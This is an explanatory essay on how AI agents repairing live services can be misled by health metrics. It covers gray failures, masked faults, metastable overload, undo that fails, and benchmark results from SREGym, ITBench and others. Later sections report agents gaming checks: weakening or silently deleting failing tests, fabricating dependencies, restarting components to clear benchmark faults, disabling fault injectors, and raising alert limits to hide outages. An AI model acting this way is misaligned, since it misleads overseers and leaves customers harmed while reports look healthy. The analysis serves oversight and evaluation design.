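Waiting helps the agent catch a delayed fault but not a masked one. If the bicycle shop's new code leaks memory, customers aren't affected for the first few hours, so healthy metrics are accurate until the servers run out of memory. If the new code charges customers the wrong price, it harms them from the first order, but the error rate can stay at 0.2% for months. To catch this fault, the agent needs a different metric, such as the share of orders whose total matches the catalogue.

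A repair can also mask a fault by removing the symptom that started the incident, which leaves the agent with no reason to keep looking. This can be sensible as a temporary measure, since a mitigation in Google's sense may leave the cause in place, but it becomes a mistake when the agent treats normal metrics as proof that the fault is gone.

### Gray failure

In *Gray Failure* (2017), Huang, Guo and colleagues concluded from their experience with Azure that subtle faults of this kind cause most cloud incidents. They compared what a system's own monitoring detects with what its users detect, whether those users are people or other programs.

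| | Monitoring finds the system healthy | Monitoring finds a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Users find it healthy | No failure, or a minor fault that the system absorbs | Early warning, or a false alarm |
| At least one user finds it unhealthy | Gray failure | Ordinary failure, which soon gets attention |

A system is in gray failure when at least one user finds it unhealthy while monitoring shows it as healthy. The definition depends on who can observe the fault, not on the type of fault, so it covers both a slow disk and a network that loses a few messages.

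In one Azure case, virtual machines (simulated computers that customers rent) lost their network connections, for example because of a faulty driver. The program that managed them checked their health through heartbeats, short messages that show a machine is still running. The heartbeats kept arriving because they passed through a local program on the same physical computer and never used the broken network. In an example that Huang and colleagues plot over time, the manager recorded the machine as down only when the customer rebooted it. The machine's network counters had dropped soon after the trouble began, but the manager didn't read them, so recovery had to wait for a customer's complaint.

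A restart can also mask a fault. An Azure storage server was almost full, but a bug made it misreport its free space, so the program that assigned new data kept sending it more until it crashed and rebooted. After the reboot the server looked healthy, so it received more data and crashed again. A failure detector eventually took the server out of service, which increased the load on the remaining servers, and the failures spread. An agent applying STRATUS's rule could have committed each of those reboots, because the server looked healthier after each one than it had during the crash.

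The problem has outlasted the systems in these examples. Seven years later, a talk also titled *Gray Failure* (Li and Huang, 2024) still included cases from Azure.

### Errors that the system absorbs

Engineers build online services to survive small faults, and the same protections keep those faults out of the metrics. Suppose a bad cable makes 10% of the shop's database queries fail, and each server tries a query up to three times. If the failures are independent, only 0.1% (0.1³) of queries fail all three times. With one query per request, the shop's failure rate rises from 0.2% to about 0.3%, far below the alert's limit of 2%.

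An agent can create this situation itself. Suppose the servers originally tried each query only once, and the bad cable set off the alert. If the agent responded by adding retries, the alert would clear, but the cable would still be bad. If it got worse and half of all attempts failed, 12.5% of queries would fail even after three tries, and the servers would send 75% more queries than usual. The agent could have seen the fault all along in the share of queries that fail on the first attempt.

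Spare machines also hide faults. Huang and colleagues warn that when a system masks failures instead of detecting them, nobody replaces the failed parts, and eventually there are more than the system can tolerate.

Extra equipment can even increase the harm from a gray failure. When a network switch stops completely, the network sends traffic around it. A switch that silently loses some messages usually stays in use. Suppose a page needs *m* internal requests, each passing through one of *n* switches at random. The chance that the page depends on one particular switch is

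1 − ((*n* − 1)/*n*)^*m*

If a page makes 40 requests, the chance that at least one goes through a single bad switch is more than 99.99% with four switches and still 99.5% with eight. Doubling the number of switches therefore gives pages almost no protection from a bad one, and twice as many switches can go bad.

### Averages and missing reports

An average can hide complete failure for a small group. Suppose one of the shop's 40 orders a minute uses a card from a particular bank. If new code rejects every card from that bank, one more of the shop's 1,000 requests a minute fails, and the failure rate again rises from 0.2% to 0.3%.

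The same thing can happen after a repair that mostly works. If an agent cuts the failure rate from 30% to 1.5%, the alert clears, but 15 requests still fail every minute. These failures could be spread across all customers, who would usually succeed on a second try, or they could all come from one group of customers who can't use the shop at all.

Splitting the metric by bank would quickly expose a complete failure of one bank's payments. If 2% of card payments normally fail, three given payments in a row will all fail by chance about eight times in a million. Even with a hundred banks, each handling one payment a minute, chance would produce such a run in fewer than 1% of ten-minute windows. Partial harm would take far longer to find, because at that volume the agent would need about 17 hours to tell a 4% failure rate from a 2% one with reasonable confidence.

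A component that stops reporting can also make the metrics look better. Suppose the shop has an alert that fires when more than 5% of its confirmation emails fail. If the email program crashes, it sends no emails and reports no failures, so there is no failure rate and the alert may clear. The alerts for the deleted voucher service cleared for this reason. An agent that had just changed the program's settings could mistake the cleared alert for a successful repair. It can avoid this by checking the number of emails sent as well as the failure rate, because sending none isn't normal when the shop is taking 40 orders a minute.

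### A status that nobody checked

Many systems summarise their condition in a single field with a value such as "running" or "approved". The field is quick to read, but it may reflect an earlier state or only part of the current one.

The agents in *InfraBench* that accepted an "approved" status were working with Pelican, software for sharing research data between sites. They could have found the fault by comparing the key on record with the rebuilt server's new key. Other agents corrected the keys but cut off a neighbouring server in the process, so data retrieval still failed. Only one of 54 attempts also cleared the marker for an open incident.

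In a task with Ceph, a system that stores data across many machines, the configuration database contained a hidden limit on how fast each storage device could recover lost data. Agents could repair the visible damage and see the cluster's reported health improve while the limit stayed in place. The cluster would then probably seem fine until another device failed and recovery took much longer than it should. *InfraBench* tested 18 combinations of agent and model, and 15 of them left hidden configuration entries like this one in place in at least one attempt.

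Across the benchmark's 12 tasks, agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked, but only 80.9% of the checks on whether the repair would last. Some agents corrected the running system but not the saved configuration, so a restart could bring the fault back. Agents passed 38.9% of the clean-up checks, though this figure comes from just two tasks. The best combination, Claude Code with Anthropic's Fable 5 model, completed 77.8% of its attempts perfectly, so strong agents often avoid these mistakes, but not reliably.

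### Checking for the fault itself

Clark and colleagues could look for masked faults directly in SREGym because they had planted the faults themselves. The benchmark has 90 problems in small applications running live on Kubernetes. The faults range from a wrong port number to a disk that sometimes returns read errors. The agent submits a diagnosis, repairs the system and declares that it has finished. The repair counts only if the planted fault is gone and the system is healthy again. SREGym checks health with measurements such as the success rate of user requests and the state of the components. An agent on a live service can run similar health checks, but nobody can give it a list of the faults to look for.

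SREGym can also add noise, in the form of brief disturbances that have nothing to do with the fault. In the noisy runs, it started two kinds of disturbance every five minutes, each lasting two minutes. Clark and colleagues ran every problem three times with and without noise:

| Agent and model | Repaired without noise | Repaired with noise |
|---|---|---|
| STRATUS, Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 41.9% |
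| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 75.6% | 76.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 63.7% | 61.9% |

(Codex is OpenAI's coding agent. These are revised figures. In May 2026, Clark and colleagues first reported 65.5% for STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 under noise.)

Changes of one or two points could easily be chance, but STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 fell 17 points, which is too much to be chance. Claude Code used the same model and lost no points, so the cause probably lies in how STRATUS works. Clark and colleagues found that STRATUS often ran out of time under noise. It is less likely that false alarms made it undo good repairs, because that should have led to more attempts, but the average number of attempts fell.

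Noise made every agent worse at diagnosis. All of them tended to treat the first plausible abnormality as the fault. If that abnormality is a two-minute disturbance, it ends by itself, and the agent can wrongly conclude that its repair worked while the real fault remains.

Agents made similar mistakes about permanent features of the system. In one problem, the front end of an online shop had lost a setting it needed to contact the shopping cart. Every component had the status "running", but requests to the cart failed. STRATUS and Claude Code never inspected the front end in any run. STRATUS raised another component's low memory limit, which didn't help. In a run that Clark and colleagues describe, Codex read the traces of the cart requests, found the missing setting and restored it.

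In another problem, an invalid password stopped a program from logging in to its database. A health check passed because it tested only whether the database accepted a connection. Agents often blamed a shortage of memory, although a successful connection followed by a failed login points to the password. One agent mentioned the password command several times but still concluded that memory was the cause.

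### Repairs that follow a wrong diagnosis

Agents in SREGym often repaired faults that they had misdiagnosed. They succeeded in 22% to 62% of the runs with a wrong diagnosis, depending on the agent, the model and the noise. These successes made up 16% to 36% of all successful repairs. The agents may have used the metrics well, or they may have succeeded through luck and habit.

Some of the diagnoses were probably only partly wrong. A language model graded each one with nine yes-or-no questions about the fault's location, nature and extent, and a diagnosis needed seven favourable answers to count as correct. An agent that named the right component and the right fault but got all three questions about extent wrong would score six, so its diagnosis would count as incorrect even though it had identified what to repair.

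Habit explains others. Clark and colleagues observed that agents often match a familiar symptom to a standard remedy without understanding the cause. Restarts are a common remedy, and the command that Claude Code and Codex mainly used for them made up 29% to 40% of their changes to the system. (A restart can also satisfy a weak benchmark without repairing anything, but SREGym's test for the planted fault makes this harder.)

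The best evidence for feedback comes from STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 in the runs without noise. After a wrong diagnosis, it averaged 3.8 repair attempts, compared with 1.9 after a correct one, and ran almost four times as many commands to inspect the system. This suggests that it detected the remaining fault and kept trying. It repaired 62% of the problems it had misdiagnosed, the highest share of any set-up. The other three STRATUS set-ups repaired between 22% and 44% of the problems they had misdiagnosed, but they made almost the same number of attempts whether the diagnosis was right or wrong, so extra attempts can't explain most of those successes.

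Even the runs with many attempts don't show that the metrics led the agent to the cause. If each guess had an independent 21% chance of working, at least one of four guesses would work about 61% of the time, and the agent would need the metrics only to detect that a guess had failed. A persistent symptom is fairly good evidence that a repair hasn't worked, at least when no other fault could be producing it, but the disappearance of a symptom is weaker evidence of success because the agent may have masked the fault.

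Metrics help the agent even less when part of a fault has no symptom. Some SREGym problems combine a faulty application setting with a tight limit on memory or processing power. The limit produces no errors, so an agent can find it only by reading the deployment's configuration. Agents reliably found the faulty setting but almost never the limit. They sometimes restored service by correcting the setting and restarting the affected components, after which nothing in the metrics indicated another fault. The limit would still be in place when demand next surged.

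The repair rates are probably out of date. In *InfraBench*, Claude Code averaged 52.6% with Sonnet 4.6 and 89.2% with Fable 5. A newer model would diagnose more of SREGym's faults, but it still couldn't learn about the silent limit from the error rate.

### Database repairs

Habitual remedies seem to work less well on databases. *DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 106 scenarios with live PostgreSQL databases that other programs were using. The agents had to find causes among thousands of metrics, business logs and other activity. In 848 automated runs, they diagnosed 32.7% of the problems, but achieved the required outcome in only 19.6% and did so safely in 12.4%. In SREGym, by contrast, most set-ups repaired at least as many problems as they diagnosed. The difference may arise because a database keeps its data and much of its state through a restart, which makes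 a standard remedy less likely to fix a fault that the agent has misunderstood.

The best automated system achieved a safe repair in 17.9% of scenarios, compared with 93.4% for human database administrators. The administrators' success shows that the problems were solvable with the evidence available, so missing metrics can't be the main reason the agents failed. A scenario could require either a measurable recovery or the removal of the fault. Where recovery alone was enough, a repair that left the fault masked could pass, so even the agents' 19.6% may overstate their success.

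*DiagDBench* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, gives an agent a description of a user's database problem and the queries that revealed it. After the repair, it reruns those queries and compares their performance with their performance on the healthy database. This catches a repair that improves the database's general metrics but leaves the user's own queries slow. The best agent, which used GPT-6 Astra, scored 56.24, but the score also covers the quality of its written diagnosis, so it isn't a repair rate.

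Fast queries can still return the wrong data. Agents in *DiagDBench* may rewrite queries to speed them up, so Zhao and colleagues use a language model to check that each rewritten query still means the same as the original. Without that check, an agent could drop a slow but necessary part of a query and appear to have fixed the database.

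## When undoing the change does not restore health

Even when the metrics show the harm and the agent rightly decides to abort, users benefit only if undoing the change restores the earlier state. This is the fifth premise, which STRATUS's proof assumes as faithful undo. It is often true, but in some outages the service stays down for hours even though the old code is back within minutes.

### Overload that outlasts its cause

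*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021), by Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, describes metastable failures, in which a trigger overloads a system and a feedback loop called the sustaining effect keeps it overloaded after the trigger is gone.

Suppose every request to the bicycle shop needs one database query, and the database can complete 1,500 queries a minute. A server that gets no answer within five seconds sends the query again, up to three attempts in all. The agent makes a change that doubles the work in each query, which halves the database's capacity.

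| Stage | Capacity per minute | Queries arriving per minute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 1,500 | 1,000 | Healthy |
| Just after the change | 750 | 1,000 | A queue builds up |
| A minute later | 750 | 3,000 | Nearly every query times out |
| After the undo | 1,500 | 3,000 | Nearly every query still times out |
| Retries switched off | 1,500 | 1,000 | The queue clears |

Undoing the change returns the database to its former speed, but the queue is so long that the database spends its time answering queries that have already timed out on the servers. The servers resend those queries, which keeps the queue long.

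*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives a condition for avoiding this. A system always recovers after the trigger ends if its normal load is below its normal capacity divided by the largest factor by which the feedback can multiply the overload. For the shop, that limit is 1,500 / 3 = 500 requests a minute. The agent could bring the load below the limit by turning away more than half of the customers for a while. Switching off retries would raise the limit to 1,500. Allowing one retry instead of two would raise it only to 750, which isn't enough to guarantee recovery.

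Huang and colleagues found 21 probable metastable failures in public incident reports and described another at Twitter. About 45% of the triggers were hidden bugs or engineers' errors, such as faulty releases. Retries sustained more than half of the failures. The survey lists a configuration rollback in three of the incidents, and in all three the engineers also took other action, such as restarting servers or reducing the load.

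Whether an undo restores health can also depend on how long the change was in place. In one experiment, Huang and colleagues ran a database at about 6,200 successful requests a second, with up to four retries per request, and temporarily took away 80% of the main server's processing power. The database recovered by itself after nine seconds of reduced power. After ten seconds it didn't recover, and successful requests fell to about 600 a second while attempts rose to about 20,000. When the normal load was 30% lower, the database recovered even after ten seconds.

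A long observation window can therefore make an undo fail, because the feedback loop may be established long before the agent aborts. The agent needs a separate, much faster check for overload.

An undo can start a metastable failure. Huang and colleagues describe a database that can handle 300 requests a second. A cache in front of it answers 90% of requests, so together they can serve 3,000 a second. If an agent restarts the cache as part of an undo, the cache loses its contents and all 3,000 requests go to the database. Requests then time out before their answers reach the cache, so the cache stays empty.

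### What the agent concludes afterwards

If the metrics stay bad after an agent undoes its change, the agent can easily conclude that the change was harmless, reasoning that undoing it would have ended the outage if it had been the cause.

If metrics stay bad after an undo, the agent has reason to doubt that its change was the cause, but how much depends on how often undo works. Suppose the timing of the outage makes the agent 80% sure that its change was the cause, and that undoing a harmless change never helps. If undoing a harmful change restores health 95% of the time, continued bad metrics should lower the agent's confidence to 17%. If undo restores health only half the time, its confidence should fall only to 67%. An agent that overestimates how often undo works will probably decide that the change was harmless, look for another cause, and perhaps install the change again later.

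The agent can avoid this by measuring the change's direct effect separately from the queue. If the shop's database runs one query at a time, each query took 40 milliseconds to run before the change, 80 after it and 40 again after the undo. Those figures would show that the change slowed the database and that the undo took effect, even while customers were still waiting. The agent could then find the retries by counting attempts per customer request.

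Clark and colleagues included failures of this kind in SREGym. In one, a hotel booking application waits only 50 milliseconds for an answer and retries up to 30 times, and a brief shortage of processing power sets off the overload. The shortage ends by itself, so undoing a recent change would not help. No agent identified both interacting causes in any of the metastable problems. In one run, Codex found the resource limit but dismissed the application's settings as a side effect.

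People also draw the wrong lessons from outages. During an outage of Amazon's SimpleDB database in 2014, storage servers overloaded a locking service with retries and eventually gave up. Engineers decided afterwards that the servers should have kept retrying, but that would strengthen the feedback loop between overload and retries. About a year later, another Amazon database, DynamoDB, had a similar failure in which the storage servers did keep retrying.

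An agent can also make the opposite mistake, blaming a harmless change, when the undo includes a restart. At Twitter, a load test pushed a service into a loop in which waiting jobs filled the memory, and clearing the memory slowed the jobs. Engineers reduced the load to its level before the test, but the success rate didn't recover until they restarted the service. Suppose an agent had corrected a page footer during that test, and undoing the correction required a restart. The restart would have fixed the service, and the agent would have wrongly blamed its correction for the failure.

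To separate the effect of the restart from that of the old code, the agent can restart half of the servers with the old code and half with the new. If both halves recover, the restart probably fixed the problem. This test works only if the halves don't share the failing part.

### Effects that remain

Some changes leave effects that the agent can't remove by restarting the system or restoring an old version. If the shop's new code emails 500 customers to say that their orders are cancelled, the agent can send an apology, but some of the customers will already have bought their tyres elsewhere. Engineers call the apology a compensating action because it makes up for an effect without removing it.

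*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent must be able to write it back without human help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the changed state. A backup of the shop's database helps with the first requirement but not the third.

Changes to data formats are especially dangerous because undoing them can do more harm than the change did. Suppose the old checkout code stores prices in dollars and the new code stores them in cents. The new code records the price of a $25 tyre as 2,500. If the agent then reinstalls the old code, that code reads 2,500 as dollars and charges the next customer $2,500, even though it worked correctly before the change.

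Waghmare and Sufi also compiled a register of 536 software tools that agents can use. Of the 203 that change anything, they classed 115 as irreversible, at least in their broadest use, and 31 as fully restorable. The register's ratings are drafts. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with an AI's help, he agreed with 75 and moved 67 into a less reversible class, so the register may overstate how reversible the tools' changes are.

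Patil and colleagues proposed limiting the possible damage from actions that cannot be undone, for instance by letting an agent read emails but not send them. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) would require explicit authorisation for any action that nothing can compensate for. Both protections take effect before the change, when health metrics cannot yet show its effects.

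### Other people's changes

An undo can restore the recorded state exactly and still destroy someone else's work. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent created a database table and another user added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its original state but also erased the row. In another test, a colleague saved a change to a program's code after the agent had saved its own. The usual undo command removed the colleague's change from the current version and left the agent's in place.

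These tests show that comparing the restored state with the earlier one can't detect the loss, because the lost work was never part of the earlier state. The researchers designed these small tests to expose such problems, so the results don't measure how often undo goes wrong.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues at Google call a larger version of this the Intervening Pull Request Problem, a pull request being a proposed change to a program's code. If a company adds one change every 15 minutes and takes six hours to discover that one is harmful, rolling back to the version before it also removes 24 later changes. If each of those has an independent 5% chance of being a repair that users now need, the rollback has a 71% chance of removing at least one such repair. At four times that pace, which some organisations are aiming for with AI coding tools, the chance is above 99%.

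Instead of a rollback, Google proposes switching off the harmful feature with a flag, or having an AI write a small patch and leaving the other changes in place. A flag is quick, but it helps only if an engineer put the feature behind one beforehand, and it doesn't repair data the feature has already damaged. The patch, called a fix-forward, is a new change with no history of working, and the agent must judge it by the same metrics during an outage. A rollback is probably still safer if it would remove only two or three trivial changes.

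### Recovery as a separate skill

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah et al., 2026) measured how well agents recover when an action is interrupted. The main tests used 12 simulated business tasks, such as renewing a subscription or moving traffic to a new version of a service. Each agent attempted a task twice under the same conditions, once normally and once with a fault. The recovery rate counts only the pairs in which the agent completed the normal run, so it doesn't penalise an agent for being unable to do the task.

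The main study tested a fault in which the remote system carried out the agent's action, but the connection failed before the agent received confirmation. Two small Llama models completed 83.5% of the normal runs and recovered in 46.7% of the matching runs with a fault, averaged over three recovery methods. Two newer models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, completed 79.2% of the normal runs. With the simplest method, which repeats a failed action up to three times, they recovered 21.5% of the time, compared with 42.8% for the Llama models.

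The usual mistake was to do something twice. With the simplest method, the newer models produced a duplicate effect, such as a second charge, in 58% of trials. An agent could make the same mistake while aborting. If the shop's agent loses its connection after refunding 300 wrongly charged customers, repeating the command may refund them all again.

The timing of the fault mattered a great deal. On four tasks that Sah and colleagues could interrupt at any stage, the newer models recovered at these rates:

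| Method | Fault before the action | Fault partway through | Confirmation lost afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the action | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Check first, then repeat if needed | 77% | 26% | 75% |

Checking first helped when the action was complete but much less when it was half done. In the half-done cases, it led to success in only one of the four tasks, a cloud deployment in which the agent could see that the new service already existed. In a task using the version-control program Git, a leftover lock file blocked every further attempt.

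These results reflect the tools as much as the models. When Sah and colleagues made every remote system recognise and ignore a repeated request, the newer models recovered 97.2% of the time and caused no duplicates. There is less evidence on undo itself. Sah and colleagues didn't test faults that occur during an undo, and they classed only one of the 12 tasks as strictly reversible. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running and remember past work, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

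### Deciding whether an abort is possible

The earlier rule for choosing between a commit and an abort assumed that undo always works. If undoing a harmful change restores health with probability *u*, and otherwise leaves things as they were, the agent should abort when

*p* > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + *u* · cost of a miss)

where *p* is again the probability that the change is harmful. For the earlier outage repair, with costs of 200 and 300 failed requests a minute, the limit rises from 40% to 57% if undo works only half the time. As *u* approaches zero, the limit approaches 100%, and the agent has no reason to abort at all. If the undo can make things worse, as with the prices in cents, the limit is higher still.

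The agent therefore needs an estimate of *u* before it makes the change. It can install the change on one server, undo it there, and check both the server and the data that the new code wrote. It should run this test under a normal load. At four in the morning, the bicycle shop gets 200 requests a minute, far below its limit of 500, and would recover from any temporary overload, so a successful test then would be weak evidence that undoing the change would work in the evening. In July 2021, Azure engineers released faulty code before a holiday weekend, when traffic was low, and the service became overloaded when customers returned to work.

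Just before undoing a change, the agent should also check whether anyone has altered what the undo will overwrite. In Waghmare and Sufi's file tests, a guard that blocked the undo in such cases preserved the later work every time, but left the agent's mistake for a person to fix. Google requires every system that its agents use to offer a dry run, which predicts an action's effects without carrying it out. A dry run of a rollback could list the later changes that would be lost.

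Some changes should have no automatic abort. Once the shop's new code has stored prices that the old code misreads, the agent should not be able to reinstall the old code by itself, however high the error rate. It can still stop the new code from spreading, pause the checkout and call an engineer, who can convert the prices before reinstalling the old code.

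## Better metrics without a repair

Pausing the bicycle shop's checkout stops it from charging wrong prices. It also lowers the error rate, because a closed checkout can't produce errors. The agent's metrics therefore improve while nobody can buy anything, which contradicts the sixth premise, that the agent can move a metric only by improving the system.

Goodhart's law is that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when governments use them for control. The shop's failure rate is a good guide to its customers' experience as long as nobody is trying to lower it, because most things that make requests fail also annoy customers. An agent that searches for ways to lower the rate will come across some that break this link, such as turning away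 the customers whose requests fail. Raising the alert's limit from 2% to 40% can stop the alert without lowering the failure rate at all.

An agent can end up gaming a metric for different reasons. It may intend to pass the check without making the repair. It may do so out of habit, if its training rewarded it whenever an alert cleared. Or it may try one repair after another in good faith until a bad one happens to pass.

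### Selection among honest attempts

Suppose each attempt truly repairs the shop with probability 0.15, which is about the success rate of the single-attempt version of STRATUS, which solved two of AIOpsLab's 13 repair problems. Suppose also that a true repair always passes the check and that a failed attempt passes with an assumed probability of 0.05. The probability that a single attempt produces a false repair and the agent accepts it is then 0.85 × 0.05, or about 4%.

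If an attempt fails the check, the agent undoes it and tries something else. STRATUS's limit of nine retries allows ten attempts. Each attempt passes with probability 0.15 + 0.0425 = 0.1925, so the agent accepts one within ten attempts with probability 1 − 0.8075¹⁰, or 88%.

| | One attempt | Up to ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The agent accepts a true repair | 15% | 69% |
| The agent accepts a false repair | 4% | 19% |
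| The agent accepts nothing | 81% | 12% |
| Share of accepted repairs that are false | 22% | 22% |

Retrying is still worthwhile, since it more than quadruples the number of true repairs. But almost one incident in five now ends with a false repair, although the agent never intended to deceive anyone and the check is no worse than before. The check catches 95% of bad repairs, but most attempts are bad, so 22% of the repairs it passes are bad. If it passed only 1% of bad repairs, that share would fall to about 5%.

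These figures are calculated as if the attempts were independent, but some incidents are harder than others. Suppose the agent has a 30% chance of a true repair per attempt in half of the incidents and no chance in the other half. The average is still 15%, so the figures for one attempt don't change. But with up to ten attempts, the agent accepts a true repair in only 44% of incidents and a false one in 25%, so 36% of accepted repairs are false. Hard incidents use up the most attempts, which creates more opportunities for a false repair to pass. The share of passing repairs that are false rises from 22% on the first attempt to 81% on the tenth. The agent should therefore require much stronger evidence for a late success than for an early one.

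Correlation can also reduce the number of false repairs. Suppose the check can't detect the fault in 5% of incidents and is never wrong in the others. In that 5%, the agent accepts its first attempt, whatever it is, so retrying can't add more false repairs. The agent still accepts a false repair in 4% of incidents, but only about 5% of accepted repairs are false. Retrying adds false repairs only when each attempt gives the check a new chance to be wrong. If the check's errors come from noise in the metrics, even a useless restart repeated ten times has a 40% chance of passing at least once.

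Chen and colleagues examined the steps STRATUS took on AIOpsLab and found that it dealt with the cause or trigger of the problems it solved. This is reassuring, but it doesn't show how often STRATUS's own checks passed a bad repair, because if the benchmark rejected such a repair, the problem would be among the four that STRATUS failed.

### Eight restarts on ITBench

On ITBench, STRATUS solved nine of 18 repair problems. It solved eight of those nine by restarting the failing components one by one. The benchmark's fault injector, the program that plants the faults, had attached each of these faults to a specific running copy of a component. Restarting the component replaced that copy with a new one that the injector didn't recognise, so the fault disappeared.

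Chen and colleagues caution that this strategy may not work in reality, especially against persistent faults such as wrong settings and defective hardware. If the shop's payment program has the wrong password in its configuration, a restarted copy will read the same password. Without the eight restarts, STRATUS would have solved one problem in 18. Its lead over ITBench's own agent, which solved 9.2% with the same model, therefore depends heavily on a quirk of the benchmark.

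The health metrics may well have been accurate in these eight cases, since the fault no longer affected the new components, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the agent could repair similar faults on a live service. Chen and colleagues write that STRATUS "exploits" the missing persistence, but an agent could end up restarting everything without knowing anything about the injector, just by trying a common remedy and stopping when the checks pass.

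Clark and colleagues also warn that in both ITBench and AIOpsLab, the fault injectors run as identifiable components, which an agent can find and disable. Six of ITBench's 36 reliability scenarios have no underlying defect to repair. A tool creates symptoms, such as lost network messages, on a schedule, and the agent can end them only by stopping the tool.

### What counts as a repair

The benchmarks' rules allow these results. *ITBench* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2025) describes each scenario as a test system with one or more triggering events, such as an alert for a high error rate. The agent's ultimate goal is to clear those events, and a repair passes if the alert has cleared. According to Fu and colleagues, AIOpsLab passes a repair if every service is up afterwards. In their comparison of benchmarks, they credit neither ITBench nor AIOpsLab with checking whether a repair lasts or whether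 the agent damaged anything else.

Each rule misses different failures. If an agent deletes the shop's voucher service, the alert clears and the agent passes ITBench's rule. AIOpsLab's rule could catch the deletion if it has a list of the services that should exist, but it would pass a shop whose servers are all running and charging the wrong price. An agent's score on either benchmark therefore partly measures how often it restores the reading that the rule checks.

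A stricter rule about alerts wouldn't be enough, because sometimes the alert is at fault. In one of ITBench's two cost-management scenarios, an alert's limit is so low that it raises false alarms, and raising the limit is the right repair. But an agent that raised the limit on the shop's failure rate during an outage would be hiding the outage. The two actions look almost identical in a list of commands, and an engineer can tell them apart only by finding out whether the old limit was sensible.

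### Habits from training

Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent attempts many tasks and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. If developers trained an agent on ITBench's 18 repair problems and rewarded it for clearing the alert, it could earn the reward on eight of them (44%) just by restarting components, without diagnosing anything. That is several times the success rate of ITBench's own agent. The training would probably teach the agent to restart first and investigate later, if at all.

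On a live service, such an agent would restart things because that had worked before, without having to reason about the check. Some of the restarts would be right, which would make the habit harder to notice.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes the same problem in the training of programming agents. An agent can earn a reward by changing the tests, changing the program that judges its work, or finding the original human solution in leaked project data. In some of these cases the final code is fine but the agent got it illegitimately, so a better test of the code wouldn't help. The researchers therefore added a monitor that examines the agent's steps during training as well as the result.

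*Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) cites 2025 work in which gaming learned in one setting carried over to unrelated ones. An agent that learned to get around tests while writing code could therefore bring that habit to repairing live systems, even if nobody had ever rewarded it for clearing an alert.

Clark and colleagues call training repair agents in SREGym a clear next step. SREGym checks for the planted fault, so a restart that only clears the symptoms should earn no reward. This check would be a better training signal than an alert, although an agent could still learn habits that work on SREGym's faults but not on a real company's.

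### Changing the check

Lee (2026), in *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair*, studied agents that wrote tests for the screens of a large business application, ran them, and rewrote the ones that failed. Lee analysed 300 consecutive reports, covering 126 days and ten groups of tests. In seven of the groups, all the remaining tests eventually passed.

Two of those seven successes were doubtful. In one group, a test required a value to be exactly 5. On the fourth round of repairs, the system changed the test to accept any nonzero number. In the other group, one test kept failing, and on the seventh retry the system silently removed it. The final report showed a pass rate of 100%. Lee puts the success rate at 70% by the usual measure and 50% if these two groups don't count as successes.

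The timing fits the calculation for incidents of unequal difficulty. All four groups that succeeded within four retries made proper repairs, but two of the three that needed five or more were doubtful successes. Lee recommends a limit of six or seven retries because this would include every group that succeeded, though a limit of seven would also have included both doubtful successes. A limit of four would have excluded them along with one proper repair, but seven groups are too few to settle where the limit should be.

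Lee's agents had a harder problem than the shop's agent, because their job was to rewrite tests. When designers change a screen, an old test can become wrong, and somebody has to update it. To tell a proper update from one that weakens the test, the agent has to know what the test was meant to protect, and Lee concludes that his agents couldn't reliably find this out. He adds that better prompts and models alone won't remove the problem. This goes further than his evidence, which comes from a single prototype and his own classification of the results. A stronger model might work out the purpose of many tests from the application's documentation.

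Whatever the answer to that question, he proposes that a person review any change that weakens a condition or reduces the number of tests. The shop could also have a person check whenever an agent changes an alert's limit or the number of monitored services falls. It would then have noticed the loss of the voucher service even as the severity score improved.

Instructions have a limited effect. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) studied agents that had to get existing programs running. When a piece of outside software was missing, some agents made up a replacement, and the tests passed only because of it. Telling the agents not to do this made it less common but didn't stop it, and some agents broke rules they had just quoted. Breaking a rule just after quoting it looks more like intended gaming than selection does, but the samples were small and a strong habit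 could produce the same behaviour. Instructions can't prevent false repairs that come from selection, because an agent making ten honest attempts is already following them.

Faulty checks seem to encourage gaming. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* also reviews EvilGenie, a set of programming problems for studying this behaviour. Gaming was more common on ambiguous problems with defective checks or wrong expected answers, where even a good, honest solution can fail. The shop's agent would be in the same position if an alert kept firing because its limit was too low. If the agent couldn't report the alert as faulty, it could only keep changing a healthy system, give up, or alter the alert.

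*Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* tests whether giving agents a way to report a defect leads them to disclose it instead of getting around it. Companies already monitor agents' reasoning for signs of gaming, but this relies on somebody else noticing. If an agent reports a faulty limit, engineers can correct it before the next incident.

Programming checks sometimes give the wrong verdict. Fu and colleagues cite a study of SWE-bench, a test built from real software problems, in which 7.8% of all proposed solutions were counted as correct but failed the developers' own tests. They also cite SWE-Marathon, a test with much longer programming tasks, in which agents bypassed the checker in 10.2% of attempts. These rates are a poor guide to how often agents on live services silence alerts or turn customers away. An operations agent usually has fewer chances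 to edit its check but many more ways to change what the check measures.

### First aid

Restarting a component or turning traffic away is often right in the first few minutes of an outage. Chen and colleagues point out that engineers typically look for the root cause afterwards, because users depend on the mitigation. An agent can move work off a faulty machine without knowing which part has failed.

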